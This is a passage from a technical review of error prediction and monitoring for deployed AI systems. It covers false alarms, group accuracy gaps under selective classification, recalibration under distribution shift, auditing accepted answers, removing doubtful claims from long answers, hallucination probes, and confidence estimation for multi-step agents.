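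False alarms are a serious problem because a monitor makes so many decisions. At 30 camera frames a second, a false-alarm rate of 0.1% per frame produces one about every 33 seconds. Ferreira and colleagues report that most monitors based on out-of-distribution detection raise many false alarms and miss many errors when used to predict a model's mistakes. A monitor also needs to distinguish harmless errors from dangerous ones. Mistaking a tree for a street lamp may not change how a car drives, but missing a pedestrian can be fatal.

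Most of the reviewed system-level evidence comes from simulation, where researchers can replay the same scenario with and without a monitor and count the accidents it prevents and the unnecessary stops it causes. In one simulation of a taxiing aircraft, a combination of monitors prevented every case in which the neural network would have steered the aircraft off the runway. This is encouraging, but simulators don't reproduce every condition a real vehicle meets.

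### Accuracy gaps between groups

Rejecting low-confidence answers can raise a system's average accuracy while lowering it for some groups of people. *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups* (Jones et al., 2020) found that this happens when a model relies on a misleading cue. For example, if a classifier has learned to recognise a collapsed lung partly by the tube doctors insert to treat it, it will confidently miss the condition in many untreated patients, and a confidence threshold will not reject those errors.

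The following invented figures show the effect.

| Group | Accuracy on all inputs | Inputs answered | Accuracy on answered inputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 900 treated patients | 95% | 800 | 99% |
| 100 untreated patients | 70% | 50 | 60% |
| All patients | 92.5% | 850 | 96.7% |

The average improves by about 4 points, but the gap between the groups grows from 25 to 39 points. A stricter threshold for untreated patients might not help, because the model's errors on them have some of the lowest error scores.

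Jones and colleagues found that selective classification can work well if the model is equally accurate for all groups before any rejection. Group distributionally robust optimisation can bring a model closer to this by training it to reduce its error on the worst-served group. It requires developers to know the groups during training, and it doesn't ensure that the system answers an equal share of each group's inputs. Madras and others proposed deferral as a remedy, since people may be more accurate than the model on the disadvantaged group. In the example, sending all untreated patients to a doctor would avoid the problem if the doctor is right more than 70% of the time and has time for them all.

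The problem doesn't arise everywhere. *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening* evaluated Google's mammography AI on 115,973 past British scans and found no systematic differences in accuracy between demographic groups, though it didn't measure the effect of rejecting the AI's doubtful answers.

### Trust in flags and in their absence

If a system flags doubtful answers, people may check the remaining ones less carefully. In PRAIM, radiologists spent an average of 39 seconds on scans tagged normal and 67 seconds on the others. The tag is meant to save time on easy scans, but it may also cause radiologists to miss cancers. Among scans the AI rated normal, screening found 20 cancers in 154,891 women when radiologists used the AI and 25 in 107,164 when they didn't. At the second rate, screening would have found about 36 in the first group.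 This difference is borderline for chance and the groups were not randomised, so it is a reason for caution but doesn't prove overtrust. Radiologists still questioned some of the normal tags, sending 8,032 of these scans for further discussion.

People may also start to ignore flags if most are false alarms. In PRAIM, radiologists accepted almost half of the alerts (1,077 of 2,233), even though only 9% (204) led to a cancer diagnosis. It probably helped that each alert marked the area to re-examine and that alerts appeared only after a radiologist had dismissed a suspicious scan, which kept them to fewer than one per 100 women screened.

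An operator can watch for both problems by mixing a few randomly chosen unflagged answers into the review queue without marking them. If reviewers miss errors in these answers that a careful second check finds, they are trusting the absence of a flag too much. If they pass flagged errors unchanged, the operator should reduce false alarms before adding more flags.

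## Keeping the predictor valid when inputs change

An error predictor and its threshold come from labelled cases, and live inputs gradually stop resembling those cases. For example, a hospital may buy a new scanner, customers may start asking about a new product, or the right answer to a common question may change. This is called a distribution shift. It can make the predictor rank answers badly, or leave the ranking intact but make the threshold wrong. The operator needs to know which has happened, because a new threshold can't fix a bad ranking.

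### Bad thresholds and bad rankings

In the earlier case of 10,000 requests a day, the predictor flags 80% of the 500 wrong answers and about 6% of the 9,500 right ones. Suppose requests get harder and the model makes 1,000 errors a day, but the predictor still flags the same shares of wrong and right answers. Its AUROC hasn't changed, yet 200 errors now get through, and the error rate among accepted answers rises from 1.1% to 2.3%. A stricter threshold can correct this. If the scores for right and wrong answers follow bell curves of equal width, flagging about 2,350 answers a day brings the rate back to 1.1%.

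If the model still makes 500 errors but the scores are no longer related to them, flagging is no better than picking answers at random. About 5% of the accepted answers are then wrong, however many the system flags.

| Situation | Errors made | Answers flagged | Wrong among flagged | Wrong among accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the shift | 500 | 1,000 | 40% | 1.1% |
| Threshold no longer fits | 1,000 | 1,370 | 58% | 2.3% |
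| Ranking lost | 500 | 1,000 | 5% | 5.0% |

A stricter threshold can even raise the error rate among accepted answers. According to *Conformal Thinking* (2026), this happens whenever the threshold withholds a larger share of the right answers than of the wrong ones. For example, a system might accept 900 right answers and 100 wrong ones. If a stricter threshold withholds 20% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones, the error rate rises from 10% to 11.1%.

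Both kinds of failure occur in practice. *ShadowTransfer* (2026) tested models that find shadows in overhead images on cities absent from their training data. Errors at a given coverage rose, but a stricter threshold recovered the quality the models had on familiar cities. In *Beyond Accuracy* (2026), a study of models for satellite images, the benefit of withholding the least confident 10% of answers instead shrank to zero as the shift became more severe, and it turned negative for the most overconfident models. In biomedical question answering, *Confidence-Based Adaptive Retrieval Fails Where It Matters Most* (2026) reports an AUROC of about 0.5 when the questions became much harder. It also cites work by Hu and others in which rankings survived a shift better than confidence values did, so an operator can't assume either outcome.

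### The softmax baseline in 2022

Before 2022, researchers mostly tested misclassification detectors on familiar images and novelty detectors on images from new classes. Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues tested both kinds of method together on six image collections in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection* (2022). They used familiar images, corrupted images, new variants of familiar classes, and images from classes the model had never seen, which it always misclassifies.

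None of the published methods tested beat the largest softmax probability across this range. The softmax score, either plain or averaged over dropout samples, was best or close to best everywhere except on new classes. Changes in the inputs still affected it, as the table shows for the plain score with a convolutional network, the standard design for image classifiers at the time.

| Shift | Accuracy before and after | AUROC before and after |
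|---|---|---|
| Tissue slides from new hospitals | 94.0%, 73.9% | 0.892, 0.712 |
| New variants of familiar classes | 92.7%, 63.6% | 0.938, 0.780 |
| Corrupted CIFAR-10 photographs | 94.3%, 72.8% | 0.937, 0.865 |
| Wildlife cameras in new places | 76.2%, 73.2% | 0.891, 0.903 |

In the first three rows, the model made more errors and the score became worse at detecting them. The wildlife camera results show that a change of location can also do almost no harm.

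Jaeger and colleagues also tested whether a threshold chosen to guarantee an error rate still does so after the inputs shift. They applied Geifman and El-Yaniv's algorithm to CIFAR-100 with a target error rate of 15%. The error rate stayed close to the target on new images from the same source, but rose above it as they corrupted the images more heavily.

They also found that storing softmax probabilities with 64 bits instead of the usual 32 is an easy change that can improve error prediction even without shift. With 32 bits, many very high probabilities round to exactly 1 and become tied. For one vision transformer (a newer network design), using 64 bits raised the AUROC on familiar images from 0.889 to 0.944.

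### Adding a detector for unfamiliar inputs

If softmax is weak on new classes, adding a score for how far an input lies from the training data may help, provided that errors happen mainly on unfamiliar inputs. Jaeger and colleagues gave a classifier of house numbers photographs of animals and vehicles. A distance score detected these photographs with an AUROC of 0.993, compared with 0.981 for softmax. It was worse than softmax at detecting the classifier's mistakes on ordinary house numbers, with an AUROC of 0.864 compared with 0.902.

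Combining the two kinds of score can give worse results on familiar inputs. In *ShiftGuard*, Gogulapati (2026) trained a classifier on CIFAR-10 that got 92.9% of the test images right. The distance score measured how far an image's activations were from the average for its predicted class. A logistic regression combined this distance with the softmax score and entropy. Gogulapati set thresholds for a 5% error target using upper confidence bounds and 1,000 calibration images.

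| Score | AUROC | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors among the safest-looking half |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest softmax probability | 0.923 | 84.8% | 2.06% | 8 |
| Entropy | 0.923 | 84.8% | 2.05% | 8 |
| Distance | 0.822 | 62.0% | 1.65% | 48 |
| All three combined | 0.881 | 80.6% | 2.21% | 34 |

With only 250 calibration images, neither the distance score nor the three-way combination could meet the 5% target at any threshold, while softmax and entropy each allowed about 71% coverage. *ShiftGuard* covers one training run and one simple distance, and Gogulapati points out that it contains no experiments on shifted images. It therefore shows how much a distance signal can reduce coverage on unshifted images, but not how much the signal would help when inputs change.

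To guard against new classes, an operator could therefore keep the novelty detector separate, with its own threshold, so that it doesn't disturb the ranking of familiar inputs. Theory gives some support for abstaining on unfamiliar inputs. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) explains that no guarantee can hold under arbitrary shift unless one makes assumptions about the shift or lets the system abstain. But a system that abstains on every unfamiliar input also abstains on those it would have got right, and research on question answering shows how many that can be.

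### Widening the training data

Kamath, Jia and Liang (2020) wrote that, to their knowledge, *Selective Question Answering under Domain Shift* was the first study of selective prediction under shift in language tasks. They trained BERT, an early language model, to pick out answers from Wikipedia passages in a question set called SQuAD. Half of the test questions came from SQuAD and half from one of five other sets, with passages from sources such as news stories and web search results. The model answered 81% of the SQuAD questions correctly, but only 18% to 48% of the questions in each of the other sets.

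Among answers with a softmax probability of 0.6, about 80% were right if the question came from SQuAD and 45% if it didn't. Using one threshold for the mixture therefore meant accepting too many answers to unfamiliar questions and withholding too many to familiar ones. The mixing caused the problem, since the softmax score did about as well as the other methods tested when all the questions came from one source.

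To address this, they trained a separate error predictor on the model's results from SQuAD and one of the other datasets, then tested it on a dataset it had never seen. The predictor was a random forest that used the passage length, the answer length and the five highest probabilities.

| Method | Coverage at 80% accuracy | Coverage at 90% accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Softmax probability | 48.2% | 21.1% |
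| Softmax, with the extra questions used to train BERT | 51.8% | 22.8% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD only | 53.7% | 26.7% |
| Error predictor trained on SQuAD and the extra questions | 56.1% | 29.4% |
| Perfect ranking of the same answers | 74.9% | 66.6% |

A perfect novelty detector would have rejected the unfamiliar half of the questions, so the model would have answered 50% of them with 81% accuracy. With the trained predictor, the model answered more questions at almost the same accuracy because the predictor accepted some of the unfamiliar ones.

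Widening the training data relies on the extra data resembling future inputs in whatever makes the model fail. The gains were largest between similar sets, such as two that both used web search results, and no other set helped much with questions that combine several facts. When labelled examples of the new inputs were available, retraining the main model on them worked better than training the error predictor. Kamath and colleagues graded answers by exact match, but 62 of 100 sampled confident "errors" were acceptable answers, so the real results were probably somewhat better.

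Newer error predictors, such as probes and assessors, also lose accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of question. *Confidence Before Answering* (2026) found the same problem for code and factual questions. Yax and colleagues found that trained confidence tracks correctness only on questions like those in training.

### Reweighting the calibration set

If the mix of inputs has changed but the model is as reliable as before on each kind, the operator can reuse the old labels by counting them differently. Each calibration case x gets the weight:

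w(x) = frequency of x in live traffic / frequency of x in the calibration set

Suppose the calibration set has 1,000 accepted answers: 900 to general questions, 9 of them wrong, and 100 to legal questions, 10 of them wrong. The error rate is 1.9%. If legal questions grow to 40% of accepted answers, each general case gets a weight of 0.6/0.9 = 0.67 and each legal case a weight of 0.4/0.1 = 4. The weighted error rate is 4.6%, and the operator can choose a new threshold without labelling any new answers. But the estimate depends mostly on the 100 legal answers. By a standard formula, the 1,000 weighted cases are only about as informative as 500 unweighted ones.

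Reweighting makes three assumptions. First, the chance of an error on any given input must be unchanged, so reweighting fails if the right answers have changed. Second, every kind of live input must appear in the calibration set, since no weight can make up for a kind with no cases. Third, the weights must be correct. *PromptShift-CRC* (2026) notes that weighting restores conformal guarantees when the frequencies are known, which they rarely are outside simple groups like these.

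In practice, an operator trains a classifier to distinguish old inputs from new ones and derives the weights from its predicted probabilities. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (2026) does this with text embeddings after a detector raises an alarm. The paper describes the result as a heuristic without the formal guarantee.

Liu, Qiao and colleagues (2026), in *Certify or Refuse*, consider an operator who promises both a maximum error rate and a minimum coverage. If the operator knows only an upper limit on the weights, no procedure can certify both promises in general, however much data it has. In 1,024 simulated settings, a procedure with the true weights certified a threshold in 583, and the promises always held. One that estimated the weights for fixed groups of inputs, and allowed for errors in those estimates, certified a threshold in only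 8. Two other methods do not guarantee both promises. The weighted conformal method failed to meet them too often in 40 settings, and the plug-in method in 662. When Liu and colleagues tried to move from SQuAD to news questions, their procedure certified no threshold, so an operator in that position needs fresh labels.

### When the model changes

A model update is also a shift, even if users ask the same questions, because the old labels record the previous model's mistakes. Suppose a new version corrects 300 of the 400 errors that the predictor used to flag each day, but none of the 100 it missed. The model's own error rate falls from 5% to 2%, but the error rate among accepted answers stays at about 1.1% because the 100 missed errors remain. The predictor now catches half of the errors instead of 80%. If the update also adds new errors that the model makes with high confidence, users will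 see more wrong answers than before.

When the model changes, the operator can run the new version on the questions in the calibration set, grade its answers against the reference answers, retrain any probe or assessor, and choose the threshold again. This is possible only if the operator stored the reference answers and not just whether each old answer was right or wrong. Suppliers sometimes change a model without notice, so it also helps to run a small fixed set of questions every day and look for sudden changes in the answers or scores.

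### Auditing accepted answers

Reviewers label flagged answers as part of their work, but those labels don't cover the errors the predictor missed. Someone has to check a random sample of the accepted answers to find those errors.

In the earlier case, the system accepts 9,000 answers a day, and auditing 1% of them means checking 90. At an error rate of 1.1%, a day's sample contains one error on average, and at 2.2% it contains two. A single day can't distinguish the two rates. For a test with a 5% chance of a false alarm and an 80% chance of detecting the rise, the number of cases needed is:

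n = [1.645 √(p₀(1 − p₀)) + 0.84 √(p₁(1 − p₁))]² / (p₁ − p₀)²

With p₀ = 0.011 and p₁ = 0.022, this gives about 720 cases, or eight days of audits. The sample should contain about 8 errors if nothing has changed and 16 if the rate has doubled, so the operator could investigate if it contains 13 or more. If the rate has doubled, about 800 extra wrong answers reach users during those eight days. Auditing 5% of accepted answers would shorten the wait to under two days.

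Comparing the audit with the labels from flagged answers helps identify the problem. If the error rate rises among both flagged and accepted answers, as in the second row of the first table, a stricter threshold should help. If it rises among accepted answers but falls among flagged ones, the ranking has deteriorated and the predictor needs retraining. A small group of inputs needs its own sample. For example, if 2% of accepted answers concern legal questions, the daily audit includes only about two such answers.

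The formula assumes one test after 720 cases. An operator who recalculates every morning and reacts to the first bad result will raise many more false alarms. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses bounds that stay valid however often the operator checks. It also supplements a few human labels with many from a language-model judge, and uses the human labels to correct the judge's estimate. If the judge finds errors in 3% of a large sample, but finds them in only 2% of a small sample where people find 4%, the missing 2 percentage points are added to the 3%, giving a corrected estimate of 5%.

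They tested this on a small language model with one human label and 15 machine labels per step. The error rate crossed the permitted limit at step 280. With human labels alone, the alarm came at about step 530. Adding machine labels moved it to about step 500, or about step 450 when a stronger judge, GPT-4.1, supplied them. The improvement is modest, and the test allowed a 25% chance of a false alarm. One reason for the delay is that the method tracks the average error rate since deployment, so a recent rise in errors barely changes the average after a long period of low error.

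A simpler test can be enough when the change is large. *Synchronous Verified Semantic Caching* (2026) describes a prototype for customer-service systems that reuse stored answers. The prototype compares the share of recent borderline matches that were correct with the share in the original data. It raised an alarm in the fifth of eight batches for a company whose traffic had shifted, and never for one whose traffic had stayed stable.

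### Delayed and missing labels

Some labels arrive late. A lender may wait months to learn whether a borrower repays, and a hospital may wait years for a missed cancer to appear. If labels take 30 days, the eight-day audit detects a doubled error rate after about 38 days, by which time about 3,800 extra wrong answers have got through. Early labels can also mislead, because a default becomes known sooner than a full repayment. An operator should therefore compare groups of cases that are equally old.

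Several methods estimate the error rate without any labels. The simplest averages the model's stated probabilities of being wrong. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) warns that such estimates are usually too optimistic once the relation between inputs and right answers changes. *Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) adapts another method, which sets a threshold on the error score using labelled data. If 5% of the labelled answers are wrong, the threshold is the score that 5% of the labelled answers exceed. If 8% of live answers then exceed it, the estimated error rate is 8%. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) instead looks for growing disagreement between models, and its guarantees also depend on assumptions about the shift.

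All these estimates can fail when the model becomes confidently wrong. For the same reason, the share of predictions a system withholds is a weak sign that inputs have changed. *Selective Prediction Intervals* (2026) applied fixed thresholds to models that predict numbers, on 18 datasets with unusual inputs. With a threshold on the width of the predicted range, the share withheld typically rose by only 5 percentage points, and on some datasets it fell. With a selection rule trained together with the model, it typically rose by 19 points.

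When true labels take months to arrive, an operator can have experts judge a random sample of accepted answers now and correct those provisional labels as the outcomes arrive. If an estimate made without labels changes suddenly, the operator has good reason to enlarge that sample, and can send more answers to review until the experts have judged it.

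## Long answers and agents

The methods described so far give each answer a single error score. One score is too coarse for a two-page biography or an agent that takes fifty actions, because a single wrong part can spoil the result even when most parts are right. Suppose a long answer makes 20 claims, each with a 95% chance of being true. If the errors are independent, 64% of such answers contain at least one false claim. An operator who withheld all of those answers would withhold mostly true text.

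### Removing doubtful claims

A system can instead score each claim and delete the doubtful ones. A language model splits the answer into claims that a person could check separately. An error predictor scores each claim, and the model then rewrites the answer using only those that pass the threshold. For example, "Marie Curie, born in Paris in 1867, won two Nobel Prizes" contains three claims, and deleting the false birthplace leaves a true sentence.

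Choosing the threshold claim by claim isn't enough if the operator wants whole answers to be right. If each remaining claim is 98% likely to be true and errors are independent, an answer with 20 of them contains an error about a third of the time. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) therefore calibrates the threshold on whole answers.

Their best-performing version generates five further answers to the same question and counts how many of them contain each claim. Suppose an answer has five claims with counts of 5, 5, 4, 2 and 1, and only the claim with a count of 2 is false. The lowest safe threshold is 3, which removes the false claim along with the true one below it. The researchers find the lowest safe threshold for each of the n answers in the calibration set and sort these thresholds from lowest to highest. If α is the accepted chance of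 an error, they use the threshold at this position, rounded up:

(n + 1) × (1 − α)

With 99 answers and α = 20%, this is the 80th threshold. A new answer from the same source then has at least an 80% chance of containing no false claim after the removal. Like other conformal guarantees, this holds on average over calibration sets. The claims within an answer don't have to be independent, because each answer counts as one case.

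Mohri and Hashimoto tested the method on 50 GPT-4 answers from each of three sets and checked every claim by hand. For biographies, removing about half of the claims raised the share of answers without a false claim from about 25% to about 80%. For search questions, removing a quarter of the claims raised the share by about 15 percentage points. For mathematics problems, removing a tenth of the steps had a similar effect. The results had a standard deviation of about 9 points across random splits of the data, partly because each half contained only 25 answers.

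Deleting part of an answer can leave the question unanswered. In one problem, GPT-4 had to add i⁵, i⁻²⁵ and i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. It simplified the second term wrongly and got the wrong sum. The method removed both errors and kept the two correct simplifications, which don't give the sum. *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) points out that the 2024 method scores claims independently and requires only that each one be true. This suits a biography, where most facts stand alone, better than a derivation, where each step relies on earlier ones.

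### Detecting invented names as the model writes

Claim removal starts only once the answer is complete, and this version also needs five more answers. *Real-Time Detection of Hallucinated Entities in Long-Form Generation* (Obeso, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses a probe trained to detect invented entities, such as names, dates and citations, by scoring every token as the model produces it. An entity occupies a few specific tokens, so a system can flag it immediately, whereas a claim may not be clear until the end of the sentence.

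Training such a probe requires a label for every token. The researchers had Claude 4 Sonnet search the web for each entity in thousands of long answers and mark those it couldn't confirm. A human annotator agreed with 84% of 50 sampled labels. In a second check, the researchers planted 904 errors in Wikipedia passages. Claude caught 81% of them but wrongly marked 16% of the unchanged entities.

The simpler version of the probe is a logistic regression on activations from a late layer. An entity's error score is the highest score among its tokens, because only some of them may be wrong, such as the last digits in "born in 2002". A second version also uses LoRA, which trains small additional weights inside the model, to make the activations more informative. The table gives the AUROC for Llama 3.3 70B.

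| Error predictor | Long factual answers | Medical answers | Trivia | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 0.78 |
| Semantic entropy | 0.71 | 0.60 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Logistic regression | 0.87 | 0.87 | 0.95 | 0.86 |
| Logistic regression and LoRA | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 | 0.88 |

The probes' results on medical conversations and mathematics problems are encouraging because the training data included neither. But Claude's labels were also the standard for judging the long answers in the test, so some of the probes' advantage could come from learning Claude's labelling habits.

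Even the best probe raises many false alarms. On long factual answers, it caught 72% of the invented entities while wrongly flagging 10% of the real ones. In an answer with 45 real entities and 5 invented ones, it would flag about four of each. Obeso and colleagues also tested stopping the model as soon as any token's score passed a threshold and replying "I don't know" instead. On short factual questions, this raised the accuracy of the remaining answers, but reducing errors meaningfully also meant losing about half of the right answers. They consider the probes too unreliable for production.

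Probes trained on short answers had an AUROC about 0.10 lower on long answers than probes trained on long ones, so an operator can't avoid the expensive labelling of long answers by training on trivia questions instead. The labels can be reused across models, however, since a probe for Mistral Small worked about as well when trained on Llama's labelled answers as on Mistral's own. A probe on one model can also score text that another model wrote, usually with an AUROC only 0.02 to 0.04 lower, so an operator could monitor a commercial model by running a small open one beside it.

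The main gap is errors that involve only real entities. "Einstein won the Nobel Prize for relativity" names a real person, prize and theory but connects them wrongly. *Neural Probe-Based Hallucination Detection for Large Language Models* (2025) replaces the logistic regression with a small neural network and reports better detection, but it also concentrates on entities. More flexible probes have tended to do worse on unfamiliar kinds of question, so an operator should test one on such questions before switching to it.

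### From reliable steps to a reliable trajectory

An agent is a language model that works through a task in steps. It chooses an action, such as a web search or a shell command, reads the result and chooses the next action. The full sequence of steps is its trajectory, and the operator mainly wants to know whether the agent will succeed by the end of it.

If each of ten steps is 95% reliable and the errors are independent, the agent gets all ten right 60% of the time. In practice, errors are often related. If the steps always failed together because one misunderstanding caused all the errors, the agent would get all ten right 95% of the time. If no run ever contained more than one error, it would do so 50% of the time. Agents can also fix their mistakes, and one that noticed and fixed half of its independent errors would succeed 78% of the time.

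An agent's overall chance of success depends on how its steps' outcomes are related, as well as on how reliable each step is. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, a survey by Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), shows this with a two-step agent whose success depends on one fair coin toss. In the first case, both steps succeed on heads and fail on tails. In the second, step 1 succeeds only on heads and step 2 only on tails. Each step succeeds half the time in both cases, so 50% confidence in each step is perfectly calibrated. Multiplying the two confidences gives a 25% chance that both steps succeed, but the true chance is 50% in the first case and 0% in the second.

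For two steps with success probabilities p₁ and p₂, and a correlation ρ between their outcomes, the probability that both succeed is:

p₁p₂ + ρ √(p₁(1 − p₁) p₂(1 − p₂))

If two steps each have a 95% chance of success and their outcomes have a correlation of 0.5, the chance that both succeed is 92.6%, rather than the 90.3% it would be if they were independent. For longer trajectories, pairwise correlations aren't enough to calculate the chance that every step succeeds. The exact formula multiplies together each step's probability of success given that all the earlier steps succeeded. An agent's confidence in a step may not match that probability, because an earlier mistake may have gone unnoticed.

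Lin and colleagues measured how strongly errors at different steps were related on ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out through text commands. For both models tested, a step was more likely to succeed when earlier steps had succeeded, and beyond a few steps, multiplying the steps' average success rates underestimated the chance that all of them would succeed. If the product of an agent's confidence in each step is far too high, positively correlated errors therefore can't be the reason, and the operator should look for overconfidence in the individual steps.

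All these formulas assume that one failed step makes the whole task fail. An operator could allow for repairs by counting a step as successful if the agent can still complete the task afterwards. But nobody can observe this while the agent is working, and estimating it means predicting whether the agent will succeed, which is the original problem.

### Checking calibration along the way

A better target is the probability that the whole trajectory will succeed, re-estimated at each step. Lin and colleagues consider these estimates calibrated only if they are calibrated at each checkpoint separately. For example, 70% of the trajectories given an estimate of 70% at step 5 should succeed.

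Lin and colleagues use a metric called trajectory-checkpoint expected calibration error (TC-ECE), which pairs the estimate at each checkpoint with the trajectory's final outcome. Like ordinary expected calibration error, it groups these pairs by estimate and averages the gap between the estimates and the success rate. Pooling the checkpoints can hide errors in opposite directions. Suppose an agent always states 70%, but 85% of the trajectories at an early checkpoint go on to succeed and only 55% of those at a late checkpoint do. If there are equal numbers of early and late checkpoints, the TC-ECE is zero. They therefore also report the signed gap at each step.

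In a test on 300 questions that require combining facts from several articles, Qwen2.5 32B could take up to six steps and stated at each one how likely its final answer was to be right. The overall calibration error (TC-ECE) was moderate, at 0.125, but the errors at individual steps were larger. At the first step, the stated probability averaged about 49% and 66% of trajectories succeeded, so it was 17 percentage points too low. At the sixth, it averaged about 45%, but only 13% of the trajectories still running succeeded, so it was 32 points too high. Easy questions finish early, so the trajectories that remain mostly fail, and the agent's confidence hardly reflected this. Only 15 trajectories reached the sixth step, so the exact size of the last gap is uncertain.

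Recalibrating all the checkpoints together reduced the TC-ECE to just 0.028 but left an error of 0.26 at the worst step measured. An operator should therefore include the step number as an input when recalibrating. The step number is also a useful baseline. A simple model that used only the step number had a TC-ECE of 0.046 and an AUROC of 0.56, compared with an AUROC of 0.59 for the agent's stated probability.

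### Research agents and the last step

In *Last Step Matters*, Li, Yu and colleagues (2026) tested how early an agent's confidence begins to predict failure. They gave five open models, with 27 billion to 1 trillion parameters, a search engine and a tool for reading web pages. The tasks came from the text questions in Humanity's Last Exam and from BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, two sets of questions whose answers are hard to find online. Each model attempted every task eight times, with up to 80 tool calls per attempt, and stated its confidence at every step.

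Confidence at the last step predicted failure well, with an average AUROC of 0.85 across the 15 combinations of model and test. Halfway through, neither stated confidence nor any of the four scores based on token probabilities had an AUROC above 0.60. At the 90% point, all five were still below 0.70. Combining the scores didn't help, and using the lowest confidence so far raised the halfway AUROC only to 0.62.

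One weakness is that in the main prompt, the researchers asked how likely the current step was to find useful information, not whether the final answer would be right. They also asked about the final answer directly, in a separate call, with one model on two of the tests. The pattern was the same, so the wording probably doesn't explain the result.

They attribute it mainly to path switching, in which the agent abandons one line of search for another. In one example, the agent had to identify a headmaster who taught a future Nobel laureate and later became an ambassador. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, with confidence of 70% and 65%. It then searched for the laureate instead, and found the right person after another switch. Its early confidence was therefore about searches it soon dropped. On BrowseComp, 87% of trajectories contained at least one switch, with an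 average of 8.5. These counts are probably too low, because the researchers detected switches by phrases such as "try a different approach", and this method missed about a quarter of the steps that people identified.

Confidence was almost unrelated to the outcome before the last switch, and the relation grew stronger afterwards. This held for easy, medium and hard tasks. The pattern fits the explanation but doesn't prove it, because steps after the last switch are also closer to the end, when the agent has more evidence. It's also impossible to tell during a task whether a switch will be the last.

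Coding tasks offer another test, because commands change files, which makes it harder to start over. On TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks, half of the trajectories contained a switch, with an average of 2.1. Early confidence was also more useful there, judging by the AUROCs for stated confidence.

| Model | Tasks | 20% done | 50% done | 70% done | End |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | Research | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.63 | 0.85 |
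| GLM-4.7 | Coding | 0.66 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.79 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Research | 0.56 | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3.5 122B | Coding | 0.76 | 0.78 | 0.78 | 0.87 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Research | 0.53 | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.86 |
| Qwen3.5 27B | Coding | 0.67 | 0.66 | 0.71 | 0.85 |

### Restarting or stepping in

On the research tasks, stopping attempts with low early confidence would end many that were going to succeed. About 62 of every 100 attempts failed. Stopping attempts with confidence below 80% at the halfway point would end about 57 of the 100, including about 18 that would have succeeded. At the end, flagging attempts with confidence below 90% would catch about 47 of the 62 failures and wrongly flag about 6 successes.

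Li and colleagues then compared two published ways of using confidence. The first makes the agent reconsider its plan whenever its confidence falls below 80%. The second lets the agent finish, then restarts the task if its final confidence is below 90%, telling it that its previous answer was probably wrong. For a similar number of steps, restarting gave higher accuracy with both models on all three question sets. Accuracy kept rising as the researchers allowed more restarts, up to ten attempts in total.

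This supports restarting over that particular form of intervention. However, the two methods differ in more than timing, since only the restarted agent is told that an earlier answer was doubtful. Better early signals might also change the result. In a small experiment, a second model monitored GLM-4.7's trajectories on BrowseComp for signs such as repeated failed searches. Halfway through, its AUROC was 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. By the end, the agent's confidence had the higher AUROC, at 0.93 compared with 0.81 for the second model.

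### Hard tasks and failing attempts

*Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* (Hathidara, 2026) appears to contradict these results. Hathidara trained Qwen2.5 7B to output, at every step, the probability that its current attempt would succeed. The reward was based on the Brier score, as in some of the training for single answers, but compared each step's confidence with the final outcome of the attempt. On recorded trajectories from three text environments, the AUROC of the agent's confidence rose from 0.52 to 0.68 in ALFWorld, from 0.58 to 0.72 in the game TextWorld and from 0.46 to 0.85 in the simulated shop WebShop.

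Part of this gain comes from length. Failed attempts tend to run longer, so they contribute more steps, and a late step is more likely to belong to a failure. For the untrained agent on ALFWorld, 20% of attempts succeeded, but only 6% of steps belonged to successful attempts. A predictor that used only the step number and the output length had AUROCs of 0.79, 0.86 and 0.80 in the three environments, and beat the trained confidence in two of them. After Hathidara removed the influence of step number and output length, the trained confidence still had AUROCs of 0.63, 0.68 and 0.81, while the untrained confidence was near chance.

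A score can also have a high AUROC because it separates easy tasks from hard ones, even if it can't predict which attempts at a given task will fail. Suppose an agent succeeds in 90 of 100 attempts at easy tasks and 10 of 100 attempts at hard tasks. A score that only distinguishes easy tasks from hard ones has an AUROC of 0.90 over all 200 attempts. Among attempts at the same task, its AUROC is 0.50.

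To separate the two abilities, Hathidara trained the agent as it acted in ALFWorld, with six attempts per task, and compared four versions of the reward. Every row of the table except the last covers the first three steps of each attempt.

| Comparison | Untrained AUROC | Trained AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| All attempts together | 0.69 | 0.74–0.79 |
| Between tasks | 0.83 | 0.85–0.90 |
| Between attempts at the same task | 0.61 | 0.59–0.66 |
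| All attempts together, first step only | 0.56 | 0.64–0.70 |

The improvement came from ranking tasks, as the agent learned to recognise from its first step, before any feedback, which tasks it would probably fail. It did not become detectably better at telling a failing attempt from a successful one at the same task, although only 15 to 20 tasks had both outcomes. On TextWorld, the AUROC for distinguishing attempts at the same task rose by 0.07 over the first three steps, but the gain disappeared over the full attempt.

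The two studies are therefore compatible. Li and colleagues tested confidence that had not been trained on final outcomes, and on their tasks it was a poor indicator of both hard tasks and failing attempts. Hathidara shows that training can improve recognition of hard tasks in shorter environments. In both studies, predicting whether a particular attempt will fail remains difficult. When Li and colleagues grouped BrowseComp tasks by difficulty, which removes most of the differences between tasks, GLM-4.7's confidence just before the last switch had an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.57. Neither study tested whether training on outcomes would help an agent on long research tasks.

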